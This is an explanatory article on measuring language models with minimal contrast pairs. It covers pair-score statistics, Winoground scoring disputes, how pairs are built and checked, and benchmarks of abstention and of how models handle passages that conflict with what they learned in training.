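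The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on each question in half the pairs and a 30% chance in the other half. Its accuracy is 60%, and it passes 45% of pairs on average, even if its two answers within a pair are independent. The formula predicts only 36%, so on 100 pairs the model would typically have a relative consistency close to 100%. Differences between easy and hard passages could therefore explain the ROPES result. Such differences can't explain the grammar result, because they would raise the pair score. The edited sentences were also harder than the originals, but this explains little of the grammar result, since independent errors at those two accuracies would still give a pair score of about 30%.

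Relative consistency also depends on the number of pairs. The ROPES model passed only about 1.5 percentage points more pairs than expected, but with 974 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce even that difference. The same margin on 150 pairs would give a relative consistency of about 80%. The measure therefore shows how surprising a pair score is, not how far it lies from the expected value.

A further problem arises when only two answers are possible and the correct answers in a pair are opposite. Accuracy then depends only on $C - R$, so at a fixed accuracy, each extra correct pair comes with an extra reversed pair. If the 100-pair example used yes/no questions, the model with the higher relative consistency would have 15 reversed pairs and the other only 5. Model A's relative consistency is below 0.1% and Model B's is above 99.9%, mainly because B changes its answer so often. On such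 pairs, low relative consistency is a useful sign that a model repeats its answers, but high relative consistency is no reason to prefer the model.

Johnson and Marasović provide a longer formula for contrast sets with more than two items, but they generally advise against using it because a model that handles two items consistently can get a high value for the whole set even if it does badly on the others. They recommend comparing two versions at a time, one with the feature of interest and one without it.

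### How certain is a pair score?

A test contains only a sample of the pairs that its makers could have written, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the pair score, which is its typical sampling error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For Model A's pair score of 30%, the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many pairs.

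The net score's standard error is $\sqrt{(C + R - D^2)/n}$, since each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1. That gives an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.36 for Model A and −0.06 to 0.26 for Model B. Model B has the higher pair score, but its interval includes zero, so 100 pairs aren't enough to show that it moves towards the right answer more often than away from it.

Bootstrapping gives similar intervals and works for almost any score. It draws 100 pairs at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Each draw has to keep both halves of a pair together because their answers are related. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies this rule to any group of related items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)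 applies it to paraphrases of one question.

Ignoring groups of related questions usually makes results look too certain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for the reading test DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

For answer-changing pairs, treating the answers as independent can overstate or understate the standard error of accuracy. Model A's standard error is 3.4 points if its 200 answers are treated as independent, but 2.7 if the pairs are kept together. Most of A's pairs are same-answer failures, which each contribute exactly one right answer and so make the total more stable. Model B has many pairs with two right answers or none, so keeping the pairs together raises its standard error from 3.5 to 4.2 points. If several pairs come from the same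 passage, one should resample whole passages.

#### Comparing models on the same pairs

Two models often find the same pairs difficult, and comparing their results pair by pair removes some of the noise they share. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores as

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' results on individual items. Model B's pair score is 10 points higher than Model A's. If they had taken different tests, the interval for this difference would run from about −3 to 23 points, so B's lead could easily be due to chance. If they took the same test and B passed 25 of the 30 pairs that A passed, the interval would shrink to about 1.5 to 18.5 points. The two pair scores alone can't tell us which case applies, so researchers need to publish the result for every pair.

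Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Seven models can be compared two at a time in 21 ways, so if none of them really differed, a 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's method with analysis of variance, which can test all the models together. The library in *evalci* compares models two at a time and makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

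#### Asking each question several times

Because models' answers are partly random, a pair can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when comparing models on the same questions, so averaging still helps a lot.

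For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimated how far apart two models with about 50% accuracy must be for the difference to be statistically significant. The required gap is 11 points if the analysis ignores that both models took the same test, 8 points if it compares them problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over repeated answers. The first few repeats bring most of the gain. In an idealised example by Miller, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

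Two ways of combining repeated answers can give quite different pair scores. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the other. Scoring each run separately and averaging gives a pair score of 49%. Taking the majority of three answers to each version first gives 61%, and with enough repeats the majority would almost always be right. The average shows how often a user who asks once about each version would get two right answers, while the majority vote shows which answer the model favours. Cichoń and Dmitruk use the majority of three answers. They also estimated the noise from using only one answer per version, and concluded that a 3-point difference between models on 200 pairs is no larger than that noise.

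Turning off the random choice of words also removes prediction noise, but Miller advises against doing so for that purpose because it can change the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 1/3 and 1 across true/false questions, its expected accuracy is 2/3. If it always gives its more likely answer, its accuracy rises to 3/4.

### Are strict group scores too strict?

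A dispute about pictures and captions raises a more basic question about what a pair score should require. Each item in the *Winoground* test (Thrush and colleagues, 2022) has two images and two captions made of the same words. In one item, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart, and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. A model rates how well each image fits each caption, giving four ratings. Let $s_{ij}$ be its rating for image $i$ with caption $j$, where image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2.

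Researchers calculate three scores from these ratings:

- The text score requires each image to fit its own caption better than the other caption: $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$.
- The image score requires each caption to fit its own image better than the other image: $s_{11} > s_{21}$ and $s_{22} > s_{12}$.
- The group score requires all four comparisons to be right.

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the group score as the main measure. A model that rated combinations at random would pass one item in six, because the two correct combinations must receive the two highest of the four ratings. Some widely used models do worse. One version of CLIP, a model that rates how similar an image and a text are, has a group score of 9%.

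Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that such results understate what models can do. They propose choosing between the two possible ways to match both images with both captions. The model passes if the correct matching has the higher total:

$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

Under this rule, SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rises from 10.25% to 67% on Winoground, and GPT-4.1 rises from 69.75% to 91.38%. Zhu and colleagues point out that training can also turn a correct matching into a pass under the strict rule. The model is trained on the matching it selects, without using the right answer, until all four comparisons agree with that matching. Their full method repeats this training, starting with the matchings in which the model is most confident, and raises SigLIP-B16 to 72.5%.

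Part of the rise comes from an easier test, since random ratings now pass half the items. GPT-4.1's 91.38% is above the human score of 85.5%, but that score was estimated under the strict rule. People might also score higher if they could match both images at once.

The matching rule also gives the model the extra information that each image belongs with exactly one of the two captions. Suppose image 1 gets ratings of 0.30 for caption 1 and 0.28 for caption 2, and image 2 gets 0.35 and 0.34. Someone who submitted only image 2 would get the wrong answer, because caption 1 has a slightly higher rating than the correct caption 2. The matching is still correct, because 0.30 + 0.34 is more than 0.28 + 0.35.

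Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how much this matters. For the version of CLIP with a group score of 9%, the correct matching scores higher than the incorrect one in 64.5% of items, but the model scores the right caption higher for both images in only 31%. So in 33.5% of items, the matching rule gives credit even though the model would choose the wrong caption for at least one image taken alone.

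Their analysis also supports part of the complaint about strict scores. The model often rates one image higher than the other for both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects more clearly. This can make a caption appear to fit the wrong image. In 60% of the model's failures on the image score, the correct matching of captions to images scores higher than the wrong one, but by too little to overcome this difference between the images.

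Anudeep and Poddar removed this difference with a correction that doesn't change which caption scores higher for each image. The correction raised the group score from 9% to 31%, which equals the text score, and they proved that no correction that preserves the captions' ranking can raise it further. The correction needs both captions of the item. When they used an unrelated pair of captions instead, the group score fell to 7%. They conclude that matching and the original image score test different properties, and that researchers should report both.

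The same choice arises with yes/no questions about text or code. A model might give a 90% probability of a flaw to the flawed version and 80% to the repaired one. It ranks them correctly, which is equivalent to a correct matching, but it would usually say "yes" to both and fail the pair. The ranking shows that the edit moves the model's probability in the right direction. But someone checking a single piece of code has no second version to compare it with, so they need the answer itself to be right, which the strict pair score measures.

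## How are sound pairs built and checked?

A pair score means little if the two versions differ in more than the fact that settles the answer, or if the new "correct" answer is wrong. Suppose an editor starts from this passage:

> The ferry to Harlow leaves the north pier at 9:15. A bus from the railway station reaches the pier at 9:05. Tickets cost £4, and the crossing takes half an hour.

Suppose the question is "Does the bus reach the pier before the ferry leaves?" and the answer is yes. The editor first looks for a fact that determines the answer. The bus's arrival time works, since the ferry's departure time is fixed. The ticket price and the length of the crossing are irrelevant.

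The editor then changes only that fact. If the bus arrives at 9:25, it misses the ferry by ten minutes, so the answer becomes no. Someone who has seen neither the original nor the intended answer should confirm this by answering the question from the new passage.

The next step is to check whether anything else changed, or should have. A program can list every difference between the two versions, but a person has to judge whether the new passage still makes sense. If the passage also mentioned that bus passengers have ten minutes to buy a ticket, the new arrival time would contradict that sentence, and a model that answered "yes" might be relying on the sentence instead of the time. The editor would have to change the sentence too, or choose another passage.

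Finally, the editor adds a control edit that preserves the answer, for comparison. A good control resembles the answer-changing edit in size and location. Here it could move the bus's arrival to 9:03, which also changes one digit. A second control could change an irrelevant detail.

| Version | Bus arrives | Ticket | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9:05 | £4 | yes |
| Answer-changing edit | 9:25 | £4 | no |
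| Control, same fact | 9:03 | £4 | yes |
| Control, irrelevant fact | 9:05 | £6 | yes |

For DROP questions about which of two events came first, Gardner and colleagues swapped the events' dates, which reverses the answer, and changed the order in which the passage mentions the events, which should not change it. They recommend listing the abilities a test targets before writing edits for each one. They also think it acceptable to try a few edits on a model before the main work starts, to see which kinds are worth the time.

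### Four sources of pairs

Experts can make edits that depend on subtle meaning, and they know which ability each edit should test. The main drawback is the time they need, which was a few minutes for most edits in the 2020 contrast sets. Experts also have habits, so if an editor usually reverses an answer by adding "not", a model can learn to rely on that word.

Building pairs with rules and templates takes less work. A program could fill the ferry passage with thousands of different times and calculate each answer. It can record exactly which words differ, and fresh numbers make memorised answers less useful. But the passages all look alike, and some combinations may sound odd or mean something the template's author didn't intend. BLiMP's grammar pairs come from templates. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examined 348 of them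 that people had judged. In 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the sentence meant to be acceptable.

Rules also work poorly on existing text. Gardner and colleagues point out that a program usually needs the ability being tested to tell which change would reverse the answer.

Language models can now do much of this rewriting. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) use GPT-4o-mini in three steps. The model first classifies the answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number, and they discard questions whose answers fit none of these. The model then proposes a different answer of the same type. Finally, it rewrites the passage to support the new answer, changing only the old answer and any words that depend on it grammatically. They use the results to train smaller models, but the same steps can produce test items.

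The main risk is that the model rewriting the text changes more than it should. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), the researchers had 28 whole papers rewritten for a pilot, and none of the rewrites passed their checks. Some changed how cautious a claim was, and others confused planned work with completed work. The researchers switched to editing single paragraphs, and about 70% of those edits passed. Deletions passed less often (102 of 198), because many removed more than the intended result or left the paper incoherent.

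Human reviewers find faults even in short edits. In *RePair* (2026), which covers pairs of images and texts, annotators accepted 92.5% of 800 machine-edited pairs as valid contrasts, even though the pairs had already passed an automatic selection. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept between 75% and 80% of their model-written edits after manual checks.

Pairs can be built from existing before-and-after versions of a text, so no test writer has to make the changes. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) takes such versions from Wikipedia's edit histories. For SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, the researchers found 1,531 edited versions of 825 passages, which they used with 3,920 questions. The text is realistic because Wikipedia's editors made each change for their own reasons, but two versions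 may differ in more than one fact.

Natural versions also need their answers rechecked. When the answer is a phrase from the passage, the Wikipedia study checks that the phrase still appears in the edited version, but this can miss answers that are no longer correct. If someone corrected the ferry passage so that a train arrives at 9:05 and the bus at 9:25, "9:05" would still appear but would no longer be the bus's arrival time.

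| Source | What it controls well | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Expert edits | Meaning, and the ability each edit tests | Editors' habits, or a harder second half |
| Rules and templates | The answer, and the exact words that differ | Odd or repetitive text, unintended meanings |
| Language model with human checks | Natural wording at low cost | Extra changes that the checkers overlook |
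| Natural versions | Realistic text, free of test writers' habits | Several changes at once, uncertain answers |

### Faults that distort the score

Wrong or ambiguous reference answers limit the score that even a perfect model can get. If 8% of pairs have a wrong reference answer for one half, a model that reads every passage correctly will be marked right on only 92% of pairs. A small gap between two strong models may therefore reflect faulty pairs.

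Checking a small sample can't rule this out. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, one of the researchers examined 20 paragraph edits that had passed the automatic checks and found all of them valid. If 13.9% of such edits were faulty, a sample of 20 would still contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time, so the result only makes a higher share unlikely. When all $n$ edits in a sample are valid, this upper limit on the faulty share is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% requires about 300 edits, all valid.

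An edit can also make one half of a pair harder. Some DROP edits did so by adding a reasoning step, and comparing people's scores on both halves helps to reveal this. Moving a fact within a passage can also affect a system's answer. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) told 15 systems to trust the documents they received, then gave them passages with one statement edited to support a false answer. On trivia questions from TriviaQA that a system had answered correctly without documents, the systems adopted the false answer 37.0% of the time on average when it was near the end of the passage, against 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. An edit that changes the answer should therefore keep the fact in the same place.

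Length or style may reveal which item in a pair was edited. For example, repaired code is often longer than the flawed version because the repair adds a check. Models learn such cues easily. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. It then declined to answer 62% of the answerable one-fact questions, up from 6% before training. When they instead used one-fact questions as the answerable set and several-fact questions as the unanswerable set, it declined 96% of the answerable questions that required several facts.

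One can check for such cues by testing whether a simple program can identify the edited halves from length or vocabulary alone. Editing in both directions also helps, so that "yes" becomes "no" in half the pairs and "no" becomes "yes" in the rest. Comparing the answer-changing version with the control is safer still, because both have gone through the same editing process.

Public originals create a different problem, because a model may have seen them in training along with their answers. It can then answer the original from memory and fail only the altered version. Asking the question without the passage is a basic check for this. Kehelella and Dutta use a graded measure of whether an answer depends on the passage. Let $L$ be the model's loss for an answer, which is lower when the model considers the answer more probable. For question $Q$, edited passage $C'$ and new answer $A'$, they calculate

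$$\text{contextual loss ratio} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')}{L(A' \mid Q)}$$

A ratio near 0 means the passage makes the answer much easier to predict, and a ratio near 1 means it hardly helps. The same calculation with the original passage and answer can reveal questions a model could answer from memory.

Automatic graders add their own errors. If someone asks when the bus arrives, the reply "at 9:25, not 9:05" contains both the new answer and the old one, so a program that searches for either will find a match. Zhou and colleagues don't count a reply as adopting the false answer if it also matches the true one. Because each pair has two answers, a grader that misreads 2% of answers at random will misread at least one in about 4% of pairs.

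### Can language models check the pairs?

Human checks are slow, so Tang and Qu tested whether a language model could do them instead. They used grammar pairs, for which they could obtain every individual human judgement. The 348 BLiMP pairs had about 20 judges each, and another 1,693 pairs in Quebec French had 12 each. They called a pair unsupported if no more than half of its judges chose the intended sentence. This was true of the 19 English pairs and of 112 French ones.

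Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair. Each model chose the better sentence in the pair and, in a separate task, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. A model flagged a pair if it chose the unintended sentence or did not rate the intended one higher.

When choosing between sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Most pairs are sound, so a checker that almost never objects will agree with people most of the time. In the rating task, the models caught more of the unsupported English pairs, 38% to 52%, but also flagged many sound ones.

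Tang and Qu next gave the pairs to ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They had chosen in advance to use Gemini's ratings as their main filter. Among pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random changed it by 0.0 points.

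Part of that rise is legitimate, because some flagged pairs were faulty, and removing the pairs that people reject also raises scores. The best evidence of inflation comes from the French pairs. Gemini's filter removed 426 of them, only 85 of which were unsupported, and scores on the remaining pairs were 3.4 points higher than after filtering by people. On BLiMP, the two filters gave the same average score. When Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, the averages were within 0.1 points of each other, although the flagged pairs that people supported were again harder for the models, by 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so the harm is mainly to the scores.

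Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models learned from similar text and therefore share preferences. In one French pair about a painter's materials, 92% of the judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums". All the checkers flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums".

They didn't test context pairs, but the same danger seems likely there. A model that overlooked the change from 9:05 to 9:25 would still answer yes and flag the pair as wrong. Deleting the pair would then remove the kind of item that such models fail. Kehelella and Dutta's filter favours edited passages for which a model gives the intended answer. That is reasonable for choosing training examples but would bias a test in the same way.

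Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges, preferably several, rather than deleting them unchecked. People should also check some of the pairs that the models accepted, since a fault that every model misses will not produce a flag. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a French test of small answer-preserving edits, combined the two steps. Two language models screened all 4,200 items, and professional reviewers then examined selected cases and a random 5% of the rest. The researchers replaced four items as a result.

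### Why controls are needed

Models also change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* measured how often this happens with 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question in several ways and discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and a second model checked that the original and the reworded question implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the rewordings agreed with these checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test.

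The study's mismatch rate is the share of questions whose result on the original wording differs from the most common result across the rewordings. A result is "correct" or "incorrect", or for factual questions also "not attempted". Accuracy can stay the same even when these results differ. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had 16.9% accuracy both with the original wording and by majority vote across the rewordings, yet its mismatch rate was 23.1%.

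The table shows the rates, in per cent, for six sizes of Qwen3. The first number in each cell is for direct answers, and the second is for reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Parameters | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
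| 1.7 billion | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

Larger models generally answer more consistently, and reasoning lowers the mismatch rate at every size on three of the four tests. On SimpleQA, reasoning raises the rate at four of the six sizes. These models get at most 5% of SimpleQA right, so most mismatches there are switches between a wrong answer and declining to answer. The smallest model's 9.1% rate isn't evidence of reliability, because without reasoning it declined to answer about 90% of the questions.

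A few faulty rewordings can account for much of the inconsistency measured in a strong model. When the researchers also required rewordings to pass a GPT-5 check that the meaning was unchanged, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate stayed at about 18%.

Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones. GPT-4.1's majority answer across the rewordings was correct for 22% of the GSM8K problems it got wrong in the original wording. The researchers argue that memorisation alone can't explain such cases, and that sensitivity to wording can look like the effect of having seen a test in training.

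For context pairs, a changed answer is weak evidence unless the model's answers to the controls stay the same. A model that changes its yes/no answer after 15% of all edits, regardless of their content, will pass about 15% of the pairs whose original it answers correctly.

### A checklist for running the test

- Ask about each version in a separate conversation. A model that sees both can compare them and notice which fact matters.
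- Keep the question, instructions and settings the same for every version.
- Include at least one control edit per pair, and report how often the answer changes on controls.
- Ask each question once without the passage, to find answers that don't depend on it.
- Make sure that "original" and "edited" don't predict the correct answer.
- Have people who don't know the intended answers answer both versions, and compare how hard they find them.
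- Send pairs that a language model rejects to human judges, along with a random sample of those it accepts.
- Read a sample of the model's answers from both halves to check the automatic grades.

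## Do models change their answer when the evidence in a text changes?

An editor can change the evidence in a passage in three ways, and each calls for a different reaction. If the editor deletes the bus's arrival time from the ferry passage, a model can't tell whether the bus arrives before the ferry leaves, so it should decline to answer. If the editor replaces 9:05 with 9:25, the answer changes, and the model should take the new answer from the text. The editor can also change a negation or its scope (the part of the statement it covers). "No buses or trams run on Sundays" rules out both, while "Buses run on Sundays, but no trams do" rules out only the trams.

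### Removing the decisive fact

Zhang and colleagues released PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 context pairs, in October 2026. It tests whether models change their answer when the supporting evidence is deleted. One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The original passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The altered passage drops those four words and keeps everything else, including a list of court cases with other dates. A model passes if it answers "1852" to the original and "I don't know" to the altered version.

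The pairs form four subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Original passages | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop | 1,000 | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where an answer needs facts from several passages | An irrelevant passage replaces one that contains a necessary fact |
| SingleHop | 762 | SQuAD, with one Wikipedia passage per question | A language model deletes or blurs the fact |
| ConOri | 791 | True passages from ConFiQA | Same as SingleHop |
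| ConCF | 791 | ConFiQA passages with invented facts | Same as SingleHop |

Qwen3-32B rewrote the passages in the last three subsets. Two postgraduate students then checked them and kept only those that no longer contained enough evidence for an answer.

The instructions tell each model to answer only from the passages, reasoning step by step, and to reply "I don't know" if they are insufficient. Another language model then classifies each reply as correct, wrong or declined. Write $y^+$ for the reply to the original passage and $y^-$ for the reply to the altered one. The three kinds of error are

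$$\text{over-answering} = \Pr(y^- \text{ is correct or wrong})$$

$$\text{over-abstention} = \Pr(y^+ \text{ is declined})$$

$$\text{leakage} = \Pr(y^- \text{ is correct})$$

A reply to the altered passage counts as "correct" if it still gives the original answer, such as "1852", although the passage no longer supports it. Leakage is therefore a part of over-answering. Zhang and colleagues interpret leakage as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training.

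They also define two pair scores:

$$\text{decision score} = \Pr(y^+ \text{ is correct or wrong, and } y^- \text{ is declined})$$

$$\text{strict score} = \Pr(y^+ \text{ is correct, and } y^- \text{ is declined})$$

The strict score is the ordinary pair score, and it counts declining as the correct response to the altered passage. A model that answers "1860" and then "I don't know" gets credit only under the decision score.

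Zhang and colleagues report 39 sets of results for 27 open models, 12 of which they ran both with and without a thinking mode. They conclude that 35 of the 39 lean towards over-answering, although the averages in their table give 34. The clearest exception is Olmo-3-7B, which declined 48.4% of the questions it could have answered from the passage and answered 12.2% of those it couldn't.

One possible cause is training that rewards a model only for correct final answers. If "I don't know" is rewarded no more than a wrong answer, guessing never lowers the model's reward. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an explanation but don't test it, and the models they compare differ in many other ways.

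#### High accuracy with a low pair score

Results for Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2026, show how much a test without altered passages can miss. In thinking mode, the model answers 81.4% of the original questions correctly, the best average in the study, but its strict score is only 33.8%. With thinking off, its accuracy drops slightly to 78.5%, while its strict score rises to 55.2%.

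The published averages are enough to work out how the model fails. Subtracting the strict score from the decision score, for example, gives the share of pairs in which the model answers the original wrongly and then correctly declines. The table does this for Qwen3.6-27B and for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same family. (Some columns add up to 100.1 because of rounding.)

| Share of pairs (%) | Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking |
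|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, then declines (pass) | 33.8 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| Wrong answer, then declines | 8.0 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Declines both times | 1.7 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Answers the altered passage | 56.6 | 27.9 | 17.3 | 32.1 |
| **Accuracy on originals** | 81.4 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Qwen3.6-27B answers twice as many altered passages with thinking on as with it off, and this accounts for the whole fall in its strict score. The effect is largest on the MultiHop subset, where over-answering rises from 41.3% to 79.1% and the strict score falls from 47.0% to 16.6%.

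Thinking has the opposite effect on Qwen3.5-9B. It cuts over-answering almost in half and produces the highest strict score in the study, even though accuracy on the originals drops by about one point. Of the 12 models tested in both modes, ten have a lower strict score with thinking and two have a higher one. The ten include Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model of the same generation as Qwen3.5-9B.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of an average strict score is below one point. The instructions ask for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison shows only the effect of also switching on a model's built-in thinking mode.

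Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found a similar effect with a different kind of missing evidence. They asked 27 models about features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the documents available to them, and checked whether the models might have learned about the features in training. Thirteen of the models had an optional thinking mode. Without documents, turning it on made eight of these models significantly less likely to respond that they lacked the answer, and made none more likely. With documents, the effect varied by model.

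In many of the cases where models stopped admitting that they didn't know, they made a false denial instead. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B in thinking mode replied that no such item exists and that it would therefore give 0 points, when the correct answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues don't count such a denial as declining to answer. Their finding about thinking changes if these denials are counted, so the effect depends partly on which replies are treated as "I don't know".

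Accuracy is also a poor guide to how often commercial models answer questions they should decline. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed some of the answer options from a reading test so that some questions had no correct option. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on the normal test, but by 42 points in how often they answered a question with no correct option. When a "none" option was added, all eleven models answered fewer of these questions, but ten of them also declined more questions that did have an answer.

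#### How much over-answering comes from memory?

Models can draw on a good deal of remembered knowledge. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with up to 3 billion parameters answered between 11% and 40% of SQuAD questions without seeing the passage. Models trained on anonymised text, which keeps them from learning most facts about named people and places, answered less than 2%.

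Zhang and colleagues say that over-answering is closely associated with leakage, but most of the answers their models gave to altered passages were wrong. Qwen3.6-27B averages 42.2% over-answering and 12.7% leakage across the two sets of results, so about 30% of its unsupported answers matched the reference. Across model families, this share ranges from about 15% to 41%.

These figures probably understate the role of memory. A misremembered fact counts as wrong, and so does a true one in the ConCF subset, where the reference answer is invented. But a match doesn't prove the model remembered anything. Some questions in 2WikiMultihopQA ask for a comparison, such as which of two films came out first, and a model can get these right half the time by guessing.

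### Replacing the fact with another

When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model must give an answer it would not otherwise give in order to follow the passage. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA to test whether models do so. They collected true facts about well-known people and places and had ChatGPT-4 write a description containing each fact. They then replaced the key name in each description with another name of the same type.

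One question in ConFiQA asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. Moore was British, so the true answer was Charles III when Bi and colleagues wrote the question. In the edited text, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States, so a model that follows the text should answer "Komšić". For other questions, the edited text changes only one fact in such a chain. If it changed only Moore's citizenship, the answer would be the real American president, and the model would have to combine an invented fact with a true one.

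In 2024, Bi and colleagues found that on questions about texts with a single changed fact, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 12.1% of the time and the true answer 56.7% of the time. A small version of Llama 2 did much better, giving the text's answer 61.5% of the time and the true answer 25.6%. They concluded that larger and more advanced models tend to be less faithful to the text. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, though, because a reply that gives the text's answer gets no credit if it also mentions the true one, even to point out the text's error.

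The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Bi and colleagues tested four models with a prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion and told the model to follow it. This raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.0% to 58.0% and helped two other models, but slightly lowered the score of Llama 3 8B.

PFaithBench repeats the comparison with newer models, which receive explicit instructions to use only the passage. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode answers 89.6% of questions correctly with true passages from ConFiQA and 54.2% with the invented facts, where none of the other 38 results is higher.

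Some of this gap may come from the test itself. ConFiQA's passages were written around true facts, so details that fit the original name can remain after it is replaced. Grading errors may also contribute, since *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that language models can misjudge answers when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. Zhang and colleagues told their grader to accept the reference even if it was counterfactual, which should reduce such errors but may not eliminate them.

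#### Results for commercial models in 2026

When a sentence in the text contradicts what they learned in training, commercial models almost always answer from the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before a question about who directed the film. Across 450 such questions, with no instruction about whether to trust the text or prior knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

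The models followed a conflicting source less often when they had already given an answer. When Jeripity Venkata first had them answer from memory and then told them that a new source disagreed, Claude followed the new source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study were more likely to keep their own answer when the question was about something well known, as measured by visits to its Wikipedia page.

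These rates are far above ConFiQA's, but the tests differ in more than the age of the models. Jeripity Venkata argues that replacing a name inside an existing passage leaves signs that something is wrong, while a short assertion or a fluent new passage does not. Earlier studies fit this pattern. When one study swapped names, models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, and when another used newly written passages, models followed the text about 96% of the time.

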